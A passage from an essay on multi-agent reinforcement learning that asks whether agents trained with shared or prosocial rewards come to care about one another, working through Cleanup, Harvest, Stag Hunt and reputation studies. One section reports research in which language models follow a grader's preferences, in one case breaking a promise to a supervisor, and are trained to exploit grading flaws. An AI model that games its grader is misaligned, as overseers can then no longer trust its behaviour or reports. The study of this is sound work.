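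A third version of the agent has learned the rule "when the water is dirty, clean", and pursues neither its reward nor its partner's welfare. It cleans in all four rows. In the second row it behaves just like the carer, so an agent that keeps cleaning after the incentive is removed may only have a habit. Experiments that remove the incentive also have to account for further training. If the agents go on learning with the new reward, each update pushes them towards picking, and even the carer may eventually stop cleaning.

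### Many reward functions fit the same behaviour

The orchard illustrates a general difficulty in *inverse reinforcement learning*, the task of inferring the reward function an agent is maximising from its behaviour. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) characterised all the reward functions for which a given policy is optimal. They identified "degeneracy" as a key issue, meaning that many different reward functions fit the same policy. A function that gives zero reward for everything always fits, because every policy is then optimal.

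Suppose an observer sees the first agent clean and assumes that it maximises its own apples plus $w$ times its partner's. Cleaning is then worth $3w$ and picking is worth 1, so the observer can conclude only that $w$ is at least $1/3$. The agent might value its partner's apples less than half as much as its own, or fifty times as much. An agent rewarded 1 for each cleaned tile and nothing for apples would also clean.

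More varied observations narrow the range. If the agent cleans when this gives its partner 2 apples, but picks when cleaning would give only 1.5, then $w$ lies between 0.5 and about 0.67. In 2021, Cao, Cohen and Szpruch proved a general result of this kind for agents that also gain something from keeping their choices random. An observer can recover the reward function by seeing such agents pursue the same reward in sufficiently different environments, or with two different discount factors.

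Even an exact value of $w$ would not distinguish the reward-follower from the carer, because $w$ is 1 for both in every orchard where the partner's apples count towards the first agent's reward. In those orchards, a researcher could vary the number of apples, the distance to the river and the number of agents, and the two would still choose the same way. Telling them apart requires environments that separate the partner's welfare from the first agent's reward.

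### Salespeople, cells and parents

A salesperson on team commission is in a similar position to an agent with a shared team reward. She gets an equal share of the commission on everything her team sells, and she spends an afternoon helping a colleague close a deal. The commission is enough to explain her help, but she may also like the colleague and want him to do well. Aligned incentives therefore make help much weaker evidence of caring, but they are not evidence against it.

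Suppose the firm then switches to individual commission. If she keeps helping, that is some evidence that she cares, though she may be hoping for a favour in return. If she stops, she may still care a little. Someone who values a colleague's gain at a fifth of her own will help only when he gains more than five times what she loses. So a test that uses only one ratio of his gain to her loss can miss weak caring.

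The cells of a body have even better aligned incentives. A liver cell leaves no descendants after the body dies, and copies of its genes reach the next generation only through eggs or sperm, so those genes do well when the whole body does well. The cell works for the rest of the body all its life, but it has no desires, ultimate or instrumental. Shared interests can therefore produce very thorough cooperation without any caring.

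Parents are a harder case for the sceptic, although an incentive explains their help too. Natural selection favoured parents who looked after their children because this spread the parents' own genes. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a parent who gives up resources he needs so that his young children will prosper long after he has died. He will not be there to enjoy the result, and he gets little satisfaction now because he cannot be confident that his efforts will work. It makes more sense to say that he wants his children to prosper for their own sake.

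So a process that rewards only an organism's own reproductive success can produce an organism that cares about someone else. By the same reasoning, a shared team reward might sometimes produce an agent that cares. An experimenter could not detect this from the cooperation score or rule it out from the reward function.

### If the reward includes others' welfare, is that caring?

Someone might object that the carer and the reward-follower are not really different, because caring about a partner may just mean having a reward that goes up when the partner does well. *Reward-Sharing Relational Networks in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Haeri, Ahmadzadeh and Jerath, 2022) defines caring this way, representing how much agent $i$ "cares about" agent $j$ by a weight $w_{ij}$ on agent $j$'s payoff. In one simulation, three agents, one of which had been slowed down, tried to reach three landmarks.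 When every agent had a weight on every other agent's payoff, one of the faster agents learned to push the slow one to a landmark before heading for its own.

That looks like kindness, and the reward function makes it easy to explain. Haeri and colleagues multiplied the agents' payoffs together instead of adding them:

$$\bar r_i = \prod_{j=1}^{N} r_j^{\,w_{ij}} .$$

With all weights equal to 1 and payoffs of 1, 1 and 0.1, each agent's reward is 0.1. Raising the slowest agent's payoff to 0.2 would double everyone's reward but increase a plain sum by only about 5%. The faster agent therefore had a lot to gain by pushing.

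The objection has some force, because human compassion may also depend on reward. If Byrnes is right, a friend's pleasure triggers reward in the brain, yet nobody concludes that friendship is a sham. It would be odd to demand that artificial agents care about others without being rewarded for it when people may not meet that standard themselves.

However, the objection treats the reward as if it were the agent's goal, and in most of these experiments it has a different role. In the simplest policy-gradient methods, training changes the network's adjustable numbers $\theta$ by

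$$\Delta\theta = \alpha \sum_t G_t \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid o_t),$$

where $\alpha$ sets the size of the change, $G_t$ is the discounted reward from step $t$ onwards, and $\pi_\theta(a_t \mid o_t)$ is the probability of the action the agent took, given what it observed. Reward determines how strongly training reinforces each action. The policy itself receives only the observation, such as the positions of apples and waste. Once training is over, a researcher can delete the reward code and the agent will go on acting exactly as before.

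Knowing that an agent was trained with a weight on its partner's payoff therefore does not tell us what it learned to pursue. The reward-follower, the carer and the agent with the cleaning habit all earn the same reward in training, so the training update does not directly favour any of them. Which one training produces will depend on other things, such as what the network could already represent and which solution is easiest to learn. Similarly, natural selection favours reproduction, but people who use contraception are clearly not trying to maximise their number of descendants.

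The same formula can also play both roles. Kleiman-Weiner, Vientós and colleagues (2025), in *Evolving general cooperation with a Bayesian theory of mind*, include an "Altruistic" player that values everyone's payoffs equally:

$$U_i = R_i + \sum_{j \neq i} R_j .$$

This is exactly the team total, but their player makes decisions by calculating $U_i$ for each available action and taking the one with the highest value. An agent trained on a team reward need not do any such calculation internally.

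This reply also counts against the sceptic. We cannot assume that agents with a team reward are secretly selfish, any more than we can assume that agents with a prosocial reward care about others. Saying that they "only want reward" is itself a claim about what they learned.

The distinction between reward and goal is also less sharp in some systems. A program that predicts the reward from each possible plan and picks the plan with the highest prediction uses something like its reward function to decide. Some systems trained by reinforcement learning also seem to take an interest in how they are scored. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) studied this in language models in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. They note that a model pursuing the grader's approval and a model pursuing the intended objective behave identically as long as the grader rewards the intended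 behaviour. To tell the two apart, the researchers used specially written documents to change what the models believed about the grader.

In one test, a model had to choose between keeping a promise to a supervisor and breaking it to complete a task. A late training version of OpenAI's o3 broke the promise 87% of the time when the documents described a grader that rewarded task completion, and 9% of the time when they described one that rewarded honesty. The tendency to follow the grader's preferences generally increased during reinforcement learning. Højmark and colleagues also trained gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model, to exploit flaws in its grading. After this training, the average shift in its behaviour towards the grader's preferences had risen from 33% to 86%.

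So training can produce something close to a reward-follower, at least in a language model, which has learned about graders and rewards from text before reinforcement learning begins. A small network trained from scratch in Cleanup has no such background, and may have no concept of either reward or its partner's welfare. The reply to the objection leaves open what such a network pursues, and whether it can be said to pursue anything.

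It is also unclear how general an aim has to be before it counts as caring. Suppose an agent reliably gets apples to its partner in new orchards, with no benefit to itself, but ignores everything else that could go wrong for the partner. Its aim is more general than a habit of cleaning, but much less general than a parent's concern for a child.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosophers Gualtiero Piccinini and Armin Schulz (2019) argue that an ultimate desire for another's welfare keeps a "taint" of egoism if the organism acquired it by being rewarded. They still count it as altruism, but call it "non-classical". Counting it as altruism seems right for judging the compact generator hypothesis, in which rewards shape human kindness. A definition that excluded every concern learned through reward would rule out altruism before anyone ran an experiment.

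### Cooperation through reciprocity and reputation

Self-interested agents can also have good reasons to cooperate without a shared reward, so such cooperation doesn't prove that they care about each other. The simplest reason is *direct reciprocity*, in which each agent helps those who help it. Suppose two agents play the earlier Prisoner's Dilemma repeatedly, and one of them cooperates until the other defects, then defects for good. If the other agent always cooperates, it gets 3 a round, for a total of $3/(1-\gamma)$ with a discount factor of $\gamma$. If it always defects, it gets 5 once and 1 a round after that, for a total of $5 + \gamma/(1-\gamma)$. Always cooperating yields at least as much when $\gamma$ is 0.5 or more, so agents that care only about their own payoffs can still cooperate if future rounds matter enough to them.

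*Indirect reciprocity* works between agents that may never meet again, because each agent treats others according to their reputations. *Reputation As a New Route to Cooperation in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Chiva Gil, 2026) simulated 500 agents that learned by Q-learning, which estimates the future reward from each action. The agents met in random pairs to play a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma, and each could see its own reputation and its opponent's. They had no prosocial reward. After each round, a central rule, or "social norm", gave each agent a good or bad reputation based on what it had done and to whom.

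| Norm | Defects against bad | Defects against good | Cooperates with bad | Cooperates with good | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stern Judging | Good | Bad | Bad | Good | Cooperation |
| Simple Standing | Good | Bad | Good | Good | Cooperation |
| Image Score | Bad | Bad | Good | Good | Defection |
| Shunning | Bad | Bad | Bad | Good | Defection |

Under Stern Judging and Simple Standing, the two norms that worked, an agent can refuse to cooperate with someone of bad reputation and keep its own good reputation. Under Image Score and Shunning, refusing gives the agent a bad reputation, which discourages it from punishing defectors. In the successful populations, once enough agents based their choices on reputation, the rest quickly did the same. This took fewer such agents under Stern Judging than under Simple Standing.

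The learning algorithm affected how often a population came to cooperate, so reputation does not guarantee cooperation. But when agents did cooperate, each agent's interest in its own future payoffs was enough to explain it. Similarly, a salesperson who keeps helping her colleagues after her firm abolishes team commission may be protecting her reputation.

Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues built a different kind of reciprocator. Their "Bayesian Reciprocator" values its own payoff plus the payoffs of others, with each of those weighted by its belief that the other player is of its own type:

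$$U_i = R_i + \sum_{j \neq i} R_j \, B_{ij}(U = U_i).$$

The belief $B_{ij}$ runs from 0 to 1, and the player updates it by watching how others behave. Suppose the player can give up 1 unit of reward so that another player gains 3. Giving is worth $-1 + 3B_{ij}$, so the player gives if its belief is above $1/3$. The belief starts at 0.5, so the player helps strangers. If the other player then keeps everything, the belief falls and the help stops. A player that refuses to give looks selfish, unless it is responding to an earlier refusal, in which case it may be another Reciprocator.

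In simulated evolution, where a type of player spreads by earning high payoffs for itself, the Bayesian Reciprocator outcompeted established strategies such as tit-for-tat, which copies its opponent's last move. As in the case of the parent, selection acted on each player's own payoffs and favoured a type that gives weight to the payoffs of others. The researchers had written that concern into the player's utility function, so the simulation shows that it can survive selection, not that learning would produce it. The concern is also conditional, but that alone does not stop it from being caring, since people also often care most about those they see as like themselves.

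Like a researcher watching Cleanup, the Reciprocator can see what other players do but not what they value. It quickly recognised Selfish players but took longer to tell another Reciprocator from an Altruistic player. Both types help a partner they take to be a Reciprocator, but the Altruistic player values all payoffs equally, while the Reciprocator gives almost no weight to the payoffs of any player it recognises as a different type, even an Altruistic one.

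## Intrinsic rewards computed from other agents' payoffs

Researchers usually build a prosocial reward by combining an agent's own payoff with the payoffs of other agents. These designs have different names, including prosociality, inequity aversion and social value orientation. One way to compare them is by how an agent's reward changes when another agent eats one more apple. If it goes up, the reward is at least partly shared, and helping can increase the agent's own reward for the same reason that it does under a shared team reward.

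### Prosociality in the Stag Hunt

The simplest design is a weighted average. Peysakhovich and Lerer (2017), in *Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones*, gave each agent in a pair the reward

$$U_i = (1-w)R_i + wR_j ,$$

where $w$ is its "level of prosociality". An agent with $w = 0$ is selfish. For two agents this is the reward exchange formula with $s = 1-w$, so a pair in which both have $w = 0.5$ is on a shared team reward. Peysakhovich and Lerer describe the change as making agents "care about the rewards of their partners". As with Haeri and colleagues' weights, the phrase describes the reward and not what an agent learns to pursue.

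They studied the Stag Hunt, in which two players each choose between hunting a stag and foraging for mushrooms. Both get $h$ if they hunt together and $m$ if they both forage. If only one hunts, the hunter gets $g$ and the forager gets $c$. The payoffs satisfy $h > c \geq m > g$. Unlike in the Prisoner's Dilemma, a player whose partner cooperates has no reason to defect, because hunting together gives both players the highest payoff. The risk of hunting is that the partner may forage instead.

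Suppose an agent believes that its partner will hunt with probability $p$. Hunting is then worth $ph + (1-p)[(1-w)g + wc]$ and foraging is worth $p[(1-w)c + wg] + (1-p)m$. Hunting is the better choice when $p$ is above

$$p^* = \frac{(m-g) - w(c-g)}{h+m-g-c} .$$

This threshold falls as $w$ rises, so the pair can start with more pessimistic beliefs and still learn to hunt together. Peysakhovich and Lerer also prove that if either agent's $w$ reaches $(m-g)/(c-g)$, learning settles only on joint hunting.

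With $h = 2$, $m = c = 1$ and $g = -2$, a selfish agent hunts only if it thinks its partner is at least 75% likely to hunt too. At $w = 0.5$ the threshold falls to 37.5% because the agent's reward now includes its partner's payoff, not because it trusts its partner more. If it hunts alone, its partner's safe meal offsets part of its own loss, and if it forages while its partner hunts, it shares the partner's loss.

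In simulations of this game, making one agent prosocial worked almost as well as making both prosocial. Cooperation was harder to achieve in larger groups. When five agents played on a star-shaped network, a prosocial agent at the centre often led the others to cooperate, but a single prosocial agent had little influence when every agent played with every other. In a "weak-link" game, where the reward for a joint project depends on whoever makes the least effort, coordination stayed poor even when all five agents were prosocial.

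Peysakhovich and Lerer also trained pairs of agents on three small gridworlds and a version of the video game Pong. In one gridworld, a young plant gives 1 point to the agent that picks it, and a mature plant gives 2 points to both agents. Making one agent prosocial helped in this game, because an agent that waits makes it easy for the other to learn to wait. It helped little in a gridworld Stag Hunt, where the stag chased the nearest agent, so agents that were still exploring mostly met the stag alone and learned to avoid it.

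These are useful results about learning, and Peysakhovich and Lerer recommend prosociality partly because it can raise the prosocial agent's own long-run payoff. They also warn that a partner may exploit such an agent in a social dilemma. But the experiments cannot show that prosociality has any effect that a team reward would not, because making both agents prosocial is the same as giving them a team reward.

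### Guilt and envy as reward sharing

Hughes and colleagues took their intrinsic reward from a 1999 model by the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt, in which people dislike unequal outcomes. With $N$ agents and payoffs $r_1, \ldots, r_N$, agent $i$ receives

$$U_i = r_i - \frac{\alpha}{N-1}\sum_{j \neq i}\max(r_j - r_i, 0) - \frac{\beta}{N-1}\sum_{j \neq i}\max(r_i - r_j, 0).$$

The first penalty applies when others have more (*disadvantageous* inequity) and the second when they have less (*advantageous* inequity). Hughes and colleagues call the penalties "reductionist models" of envy and guilt.

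With two agents, only one penalty can apply at a time. If agent $i$ is ahead, its reward is

$$r_i - \beta(r_i - r_j) = (1-\beta)r_i + \beta r_j ,$$

and if it is behind, its reward is

$$r_i - \alpha(r_j - r_i) = (1+\alpha)r_i - \alpha r_j .$$

So guilt is partial reward sharing that applies only when the agent is ahead. At $\beta = 0.5$, the agent that is ahead receives the average of both payoffs, as it would on a team. In a larger group, an agent ahead of everyone receives $1-\beta$ times its own payoff plus $\beta$ times the average of the others', which is the reward exchange formula with $s = 1-\beta$. Envy is the reverse of sharing, since the agent's reward falls when the other agent earns more.

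Hughes and colleagues got their strongest results with $\alpha = 5$ and $\beta = 0.05$. A $\beta$ of 0.05 looks like a very small share, but the formula above compares payoffs at a single moment, and agents in a gridworld eat at different times. The researchers therefore compared running totals of recent payoffs,

$$e_j^t = \eta\, e_j^{t-1} + r_j^t ,$$

in which older apples gradually fade. (They write the decay rate $\eta$ as a product of two other parameters.) An apple stays in the total for many steps, and an agent that is ahead pays a penalty for it at every one of them.

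A later study from the same group used $\eta = 0.975$ and a discount factor of 0.99. With those values, the guilt penalties for eating one apple add up to about $0.05/(1 - 0.975 \times 0.99) \approx 1.4$, as long as the agent stays ahead of everyone. This is more than the reward of 1 it gets for the apple. With five agents, an apple eaten by another agent is worth about 0.36 to it. While it is ahead, the agent therefore does better by letting others eat than by eating.

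Hughes and colleagues argue that guilt can make cooperation more rewarding than defection even in the short term. Suppose a defector gets $d$, a cooperator gets $c < d$, and $x$ of the $N$ agents cooperate. Guilt reduces the defector's payoff to about $d - \beta(d-c)x/N$, which is below $c$ only if $\beta x/N$ is greater than 1. That is impossible with $\beta = 0.05$ unless the running totals multiply the effect of guilt.

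In Cleanup, groups of five guilty agents earned a large collective return, and two of the five consistently did most of the cleaning. Agents on individual reward failed. Hughes and colleagues explain that cleaning is the fastest way for an agent to reduce its guilt penalty, "since doing so creates more apples for others to consume". On this explanation, the agents' incentives are aligned, because each agent's reward goes up when the others eat. Guilt worked only when most of the group had it, and a selfish agent could exploit guilty ones. Envy did not help in Cleanup.

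Wei and colleagues call their combination of altruism and fairness a reward-sharing mechanism. They found that the amount of cleaning rose with the weight on the other agent's return and hardly changed with the fairness coefficient.

In Harvest, guilt improved results only slightly, and envy improved them much more. A single envious agent among five was enough to sustain the orchard, because it fined agents that picked too much. The incentive to fine is strong. In the two-agent formula with $\alpha = 5$, an agent that is behind and gives up 1 to take 50 from the other raises its reward by $-6 + 250 = 244$, provided that it is still behind afterwards. The fines wasted a large part of what the group gained, but the apples lasted longer and the group ate more of them. These two measures of cooperation improved because of a reward that goes up when others do worse, so it would be strange to read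 them as evidence of concern for others.

Hughes and colleagues then delayed the intrinsic reward to test whether its timing mattered. Its benefit disappeared, both for guilt in Cleanup and for envy in Harvest. They conclude that an important function of inequity aversion is to improve credit assignment. A free-rider in Cleanup normally loses reward only much later, when the apples run out. The guilt penalty comes almost at once, and they call it an "early warning system".

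If the agents had acquired a preference for equal outcomes, a delay might have slowed their learning but left some of the benefit. The result fits better with guilt acting as an immediate training signal, like the bonus for dropping the key in Malenfant and Richards's experiment. But a late penalty also falls on whatever the agent happens to be doing by then, so the result doesn't show that only timing matters.

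### Social value orientation

*Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning* (McKee, Gemp and colleagues, 2020) starts from a theory in social psychology that people in a game respond to an "effective" table of payoffs, which they produce by adjusting the given payoffs to suit their preferences. An altruist, for example, replaces her own payoffs with the other player's. This adjustment is the same step as pooling the payoffs in the Prisoner's Dilemma, except that each person does it in her own head.

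To give agents such preferences, McKee and colleagues described the balance between an agent's payoff and the average payoff $\bar r_{-i}$ of the others as an angle:

$$\theta = \arctan\left(\frac{\bar r_{-i}}{r_i}\right), \qquad U_i = r_i - k\,|\theta^* - \theta| .$$

The target angle $\theta^*$ is the agent's *social value orientation*, and $k$ sets the strength of the penalty for deviating from it. As in Hughes and colleagues' design, the payoffs are running totals. An agent with 4 apples whose companions average 2 has an angle of 27°. If the companions' average rises to 4 while the agent still has 4, its angle becomes 45°.

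McKee and colleagues themselves call this a mechanism for "reward sharing", and the target angle determines what kind:

- At 90° ("altruistic"), the penalty falls as others earn more.
- At 45° ("prosocial"), it falls while the agent is ahead and grows while it is behind, which amounts to guilt and envy combined.
- At 0° ("individualistic"), it grows whenever others earn more.

However, the penalty depends only on the ratio between the agent's harvest and its companions' average, so doubling everyone's harvest leaves it unchanged. An "altruistic" agent can reach its 90° target just by not eating, whether its companions average 1 apple or 100. Once it is there, this part of its reward gives it no reason to help them further.

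McKee and colleagues trained populations of 30 agents, drawing five at a time to play Cleanup or HarvestPatch, a version of Harvest in which the apples grow in separate patches. In some populations all the agents had the same target, and in others the targets varied, with a standard deviation of about 6° to 11°.

| Population | HarvestPatch: return | HarvestPatch: equality | Cleanup: return | Cleanup: equality |
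|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 0° | 588 | 0.90 | −10 | 0.16 |
| All 45° | 666 | 0.97 | 1 | 0.54 |
| All 90° | 1553 | 0.29 | 564 | 0.41 |
| Mixed, average 45° | 764 | 0.95 | 6 | 0.38 |
| Mixed, average 60° | 861 | 0.91 | 319 | 0.64 |
| Mixed, average 75° | 1168 | 0.76 | 1939 | 0.87 |

Populations of pure altruists earned a lot but shared it very unequally. Most agents did the work and a few ate the apples. McKee and colleagues describe those few as shouldering the "burden" of being selfish. An altruist's reward depends on somebody else eating, so a few members of an altruistic group have to eat and miss their own target.

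McKee and colleagues credit diversity for the better results of the mixed populations. The median agent in a mixed population earned 27.8 in HarvestPatch, against 15.8 in a uniform one, and 14.4 against 4.2 in Cleanup. But these populations differed in average target as well as diversity, because no population had every agent at a target of 75°. They tested only one average, 45°, in both mixed and uniform populations, and there diversity made little difference: 764 against 666 in HarvestPatch, with a standard deviation of 236 for the mixed populations, and 6 against 1 in Cleanup.

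Among the mixed populations, a wider spread of targets seemed to help slightly in HarvestPatch when the average target was high, but the corresponding effect in Cleanup was not statistically significant. The increase from 564 to 1939 in Cleanup may therefore be due as much to a target short of full altruism as to diversity. In SocialJax, too, agents did better in Clean Up when they gave others' payoffs half weight rather than full weight.

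McKee and colleagues also examined one mixed population in each game. Agents with higher targets cleaned more waste, were more likely to spare the last apple in a patch, and set off for the river while apples were still in view. An incentive account predicts this clear relationship between reward and behaviour, since the agents whose rewards depended most on others' payoffs did the most for others. An account on which the agents had come to care about others to different degrees also predicts it.

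### Agents with unequal payoffs

Inequity aversion and a 45° orientation both treat a difference in earnings as a sign that someone is behaving badly. *Fairness over Equality* (Demir, Aydın and colleagues, 2026) points out that this assumption fails when agents earn different amounts for the same behaviour.

They give the example of two prisoners, one of whom has a previous conviction that adds five years to any sentence. If that prisoner defects and the other cooperates, the defector gets 5 years and the cooperator gets 3. An inequity-averse reward would therefore apply the guilt penalty to the cooperator, who was exploited but is still better off.

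Demir and colleagues tested this in a ten-agent version of Harvest where an apple gave half the agents a reward of 1.5 and the rest 0.5. Agents could fire a beam that removed another agent from play for 25 steps. With inequity aversion, the low-reward agents received such large penalties for being behind that they stopped moving, and the high-reward agents collected the remaining apples. With social value orientation, both types fired about equally often, but the high-reward agents spent more time out of play. Demir and colleagues infer that the low-reward agents targeted the high-reward agents because this narrowed the gap in payoffs.

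They then changed the reward in three ways. They measured each agent's recent earnings $e_i$ against its own lowest and highest values so far,

$$\hat e_i = \frac{e_i - e_i^{\min}}{e_i^{\max} - e_i^{\min}} ,$$

so that agents compared how well they were doing by their own standards. They also allowed the social term to weigh more heavily on agents with more power over the environment, and replaced global information about earnings with estimates that agents passed on when they could see one another. With these changes, both types of agent cooperated and the targeting stopped.

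The adjusted reward is fairer, and the experiment also shows how closely the agents' behaviour followed the formula. An agent that cared about its higher-earning neighbours would have no reason to knock them out of the game. These agents did so when it increased their "prosocial" reward, and stopped when the researchers rewrote the reward. Other versions of the same reward had looked like kindness in games where everyone earned the same amount per apple.

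### Evolved rewards and selection by group success

In all these designs, a researcher wrote the prosocial formula. In *Evolving intrinsic motivations for altruistic behavior*, Wang, Hughes and colleagues (2018) tried to evolve one in simulation instead. If selection produced a concern for others' payoffs that nobody had specified, that would be more interesting for the compact generator hypothesis than another hand-written reward.

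Each agent had a policy network, which chose its actions, and a small *reward network*, which calculated an intrinsic reward from all five players' recent payoffs:

$$u_i = \mathbf{v}^{\top}\sigma(\mathbf{W}^{\top}\mathbf{f}_i + \mathbf{b}).$$

Here $\mathbf{f}_i$ lists the payoffs, with the agent's own first, and $\sigma$ replaces negative numbers with zero. Evolution set the parameters $\mathbf{W}$, $\mathbf{b}$ and $\mathbf{v}$. Within an agent's lifetime, its policy learned to maximise its own payoff plus $u_i$. Over longer periods, copies of networks with higher fitness, with small random changes, replaced networks with lower fitness in a population of 50.

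Wang and colleagues compared several ways of grouping the agents and measuring fitness. *Assortative matching* ranked agents by how cooperative they had recently been and grouped those of similar rank. In Cleanup, the ranking used the time an agent had spent cleaning.

| Matching | Reward network | Fitness of reward network | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | None | – | About 0 in Cleanup, 400 in Harvest |
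| Random | One per agent | Agent's own return | No better in Cleanup, moderately better in Harvest |
| Assortative | None | – | Same as random matching with no network |
| Assortative | One per agent | Agent's own return | Very high returns |
| Random | One shared by all five players | Group's total return | Very high returns |

In the last arrangement, all five players in an episode shared one reward network, and evolution selected reward networks by the players' collective return. This restores a team reward at the outer level, although each policy still learned from its own payoff plus the intrinsic reward and was still selected by its individual return. The researchers also used collective return to judge success.

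It is not surprising that something like reward sharing evolved under that criterion. Wang and colleagues examined the networks and concluded that in Cleanup "it was enough to simply find other agents' being rewarded as intrinsically rewarding". Harvest required a more complicated function, with two large weights of opposite sign.

Unlike a plain team reward, evolution could search for a form of sharing that was easy to learn from. Wang and colleagues suggest that it turned the group's long-term success into rewards that arrive quickly. This is the credit assignment explanation again, except that selection chose the formula instead of a researcher. But the pressure towards concern for others' payoffs came from the fitness rule.

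Assortative matching is a better candidate for evolution without a team reward, because fitness there was the agent's own return. However, the matching itself made cooperation advantageous, since an agent whose reward network led it to clean was grouped with other cleaners and so got a higher return. It also relied on a signal that agents could not fake, because the researchers' code counted each agent's cleaning. Matching without a reward network did not help, presumably because an agent learning within an episode still gained nothing by cleaning. The benefit came later, when the agent was matched with other cleaners, and only the slower process of selection could respond to it.

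Genetic relatedness offers a more natural way to align these interests. *Inclusive Fitness as a Key Step Towards More Advanced Social Behaviors* (2025) describes agents whose reward includes other agents' payoffs, weighted by how many genes they share. If two agents share three of their four genes, each adds 0.75 of the other's payoff to its own. In the earlier Prisoner's Dilemma, cooperating against a cooperator then earns $3 + 0.75 \times 3 = 5.25$, while defecting earns 5. Against a defector, cooperating earns 3.75 and defecting earns 1.75. Cooperation is now dominant, as it was with pooled payoffs. The researchers wrote the weighting into the reward because they reasoned that an agent should promote copies of its genes wherever they are.

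In Cleanup, Wang and colleagues got cooperation only when the fitness rule or the matching already tied a reward network's success to how well others did. With random matching and individual fitness, the reward networks evolved to be selfish. This result is compatible with an evolutionary explanation of human kindness, since our ancestors may well have lived among relatives and in competing groups. But Wang and colleagues assumed those conditions, so their experiment cannot be evidence that our ancestors lived that way.

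Wang and colleagues also assumed that agents have perfect knowledge of one another's rewards, and the other designs here depend on similar information. Even in Demir and colleagues' local version, agents that can see each other exchange exact numbers. A brain has no such access to another person's feelings, and Byrnes's proposed circuit is meant to solve that problem.

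## Intrinsic rewards that do not read other agents' payoffs

A brain has to infer how other people are doing from their faces, voices and behaviour, and its innate drives have to respond to that inference. A reward calculated from other agents' payoffs skips both steps, so using one means assuming part of what the compact generator hypothesis has to explain.

The second step is difficult because each brain learns its own concepts. In *Human values and biases are inaccessible to the genome*, Turner (2022) compares this step to searching a trained neural network for its concept of a tree, and infers that the genome cannot directly make us afraid of death.

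Byrnes gives a simpler example in *Social drives 1*. The genome can build a crude detector for a spider you can see, but not for one you only know is nearby. If the bad feeling depended on the detector alone, you could get rid of it by closing your eyes. Byrnes therefore proposes that learned predictors feed into the reward signal, so that the thought of the spider is unpleasant too, and that sympathy for an absent friend works the same way. Agents in Cleanup with a payoff-based reward never face this problem, because the simulator provides every agent's apple count whether or not any agent is watching.

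### A reward for influencing others

Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018), in *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, designed a social reward that uses no information about payoffs. Agent $k$ receives $\alpha e_k + \beta c_k$, where $e_k$ is its own payoff and $c_k$ measures how much its action changed what the other agents were likely to do:

$$c_k = \sum_{j \neq k} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\!\left[\,p(a_j \mid a_k, s_j)\;\Big\|\;\sum_{\tilde a_k} p(a_j \mid \tilde a_k, s_j)\,p(\tilde a_k \mid s_j)\right].$$

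The first distribution gives the probability of each action $j$ might take next, given what $k$ did and what $j$ observes ($s_j$). The second is a counterfactual average of how $j$ would have responded to each action $\tilde a_k$ that $k$ could have chosen, weighted by how likely $k$ was to choose it. The Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far apart the two distributions are, and is zero when they are identical.

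Suppose agent $k$ walks towards the orchard half the time and stands still half the time. Agent $j$ heads for the orchard with probability 0.9 if $k$ walks and 0.1 if $k$ stands still, so its overall probability of heading there is 0.5. Walking earns $k$ an influence reward of $0.9\ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1\ln(0.1/0.5) \approx 0.37$. Standing still earns the same, so the formula rewards $k$ equally for sending $j$ towards the apples and for keeping it away.

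Jaques and colleagues built three versions of the influence reward. In the basic one, the training code looks up the other agents' policies, which a brain cannot do, just as it cannot look up their payoffs. In the second, agents send one another symbols and earn the reward when a symbol changes what a listener does. In the third, which needs no access to the others' payoffs or policies, each agent learns to predict the others' actions from what it can see and uses those predictions to estimate its influence.

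| Groups of five agents | Cleanup: collective return | Harvest: collective return |
|---|---|---|
| Individual reward | 89 | 485 |
| Inequity aversion (from Hughes and colleagues) | 275 | 750 |
| Influence, basic | 190 | 1073 |
| Influence through messages | 166 | 951 |
| Influence with a learned model of others | 392 | 588 |

All three versions beat individual reward in both games. Against inequity aversion the results were mixed, and no single version won in both games.

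Agents in the basic version could also see what the others were doing, even outside their normal field of view, which alone might have helped them coordinate. Jaques and colleagues therefore trained a "visible actions" group with the same information but no influence reward. This group earned a higher collective return than agents trained on individual reward, but agents with the influence reward eventually earned significantly more than both in both games. In the third version, learning to predict the others also helped by itself, and the influence reward helped more.

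One Cleanup recording suggests how the reward worked. The only agent with an influence reward moved when it was chasing an apple and otherwise stood still. The others could therefore tell from its movements whether there were apples they could not see, which gave them a reason to respond to it. The influencer's behavior was useful to them, although its reward had no term for whether they ate.

In a separate test, an agent could free another from a box or eat from an unlimited supply of apples. Agents on individual reward never opened the box. Agents with the influence reward opened it in 88% of episodes, usually within the first few steps. Freeing the other agent is a good way to gain influence, because an agent that can move around has many more ways to respond than one in a box, so the result doesn't show compassion. An influence-seeking agent might be just as ready to lock up a free agent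 if doing so changed that agent's behaviour enough.

Jaques and colleagues warn that "it may be possible to influence another agent in a non-cooperative way", and that the result may depend on the game and on the weight given to influence. They argue that messages avoid this problem because listeners are trained only on their own payoffs and learn to ignore messages that don't help them. In support, they found that the agents influenced most by messages also tended to earn more (a correlation of 0.67 in Cleanup and 0.34 in Harvest). This is a good reason to expect honest messages in these games, where agents meet repeatedly and would learn to ignore a liar. But this explanation of honesty relies on what listeners respond to and doesn't require the speaker to care about them.

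The researchers also trained agents on their own payoff plus a weight $\eta$ times the sum of everyone else's. In both games the best weight was 0.85, which is close to a full team reward, and it raised the collective return. But the payoffs were very unequal. In Cleanup, every group that scored above 20 had at least one member whose return was zero or negative. The table of final scores omits these agents, so it does not show whether influence did better than the obvious alternative of sharing rewards.

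In some Harvest runs, one agent never learned to pick apples, and the group's return was very high because there was one fewer agent to strip the orchard. Jaques and colleagues were right to exclude these runs, but they show that the collective return, used as the cooperation score, is weak evidence about agents' motives.

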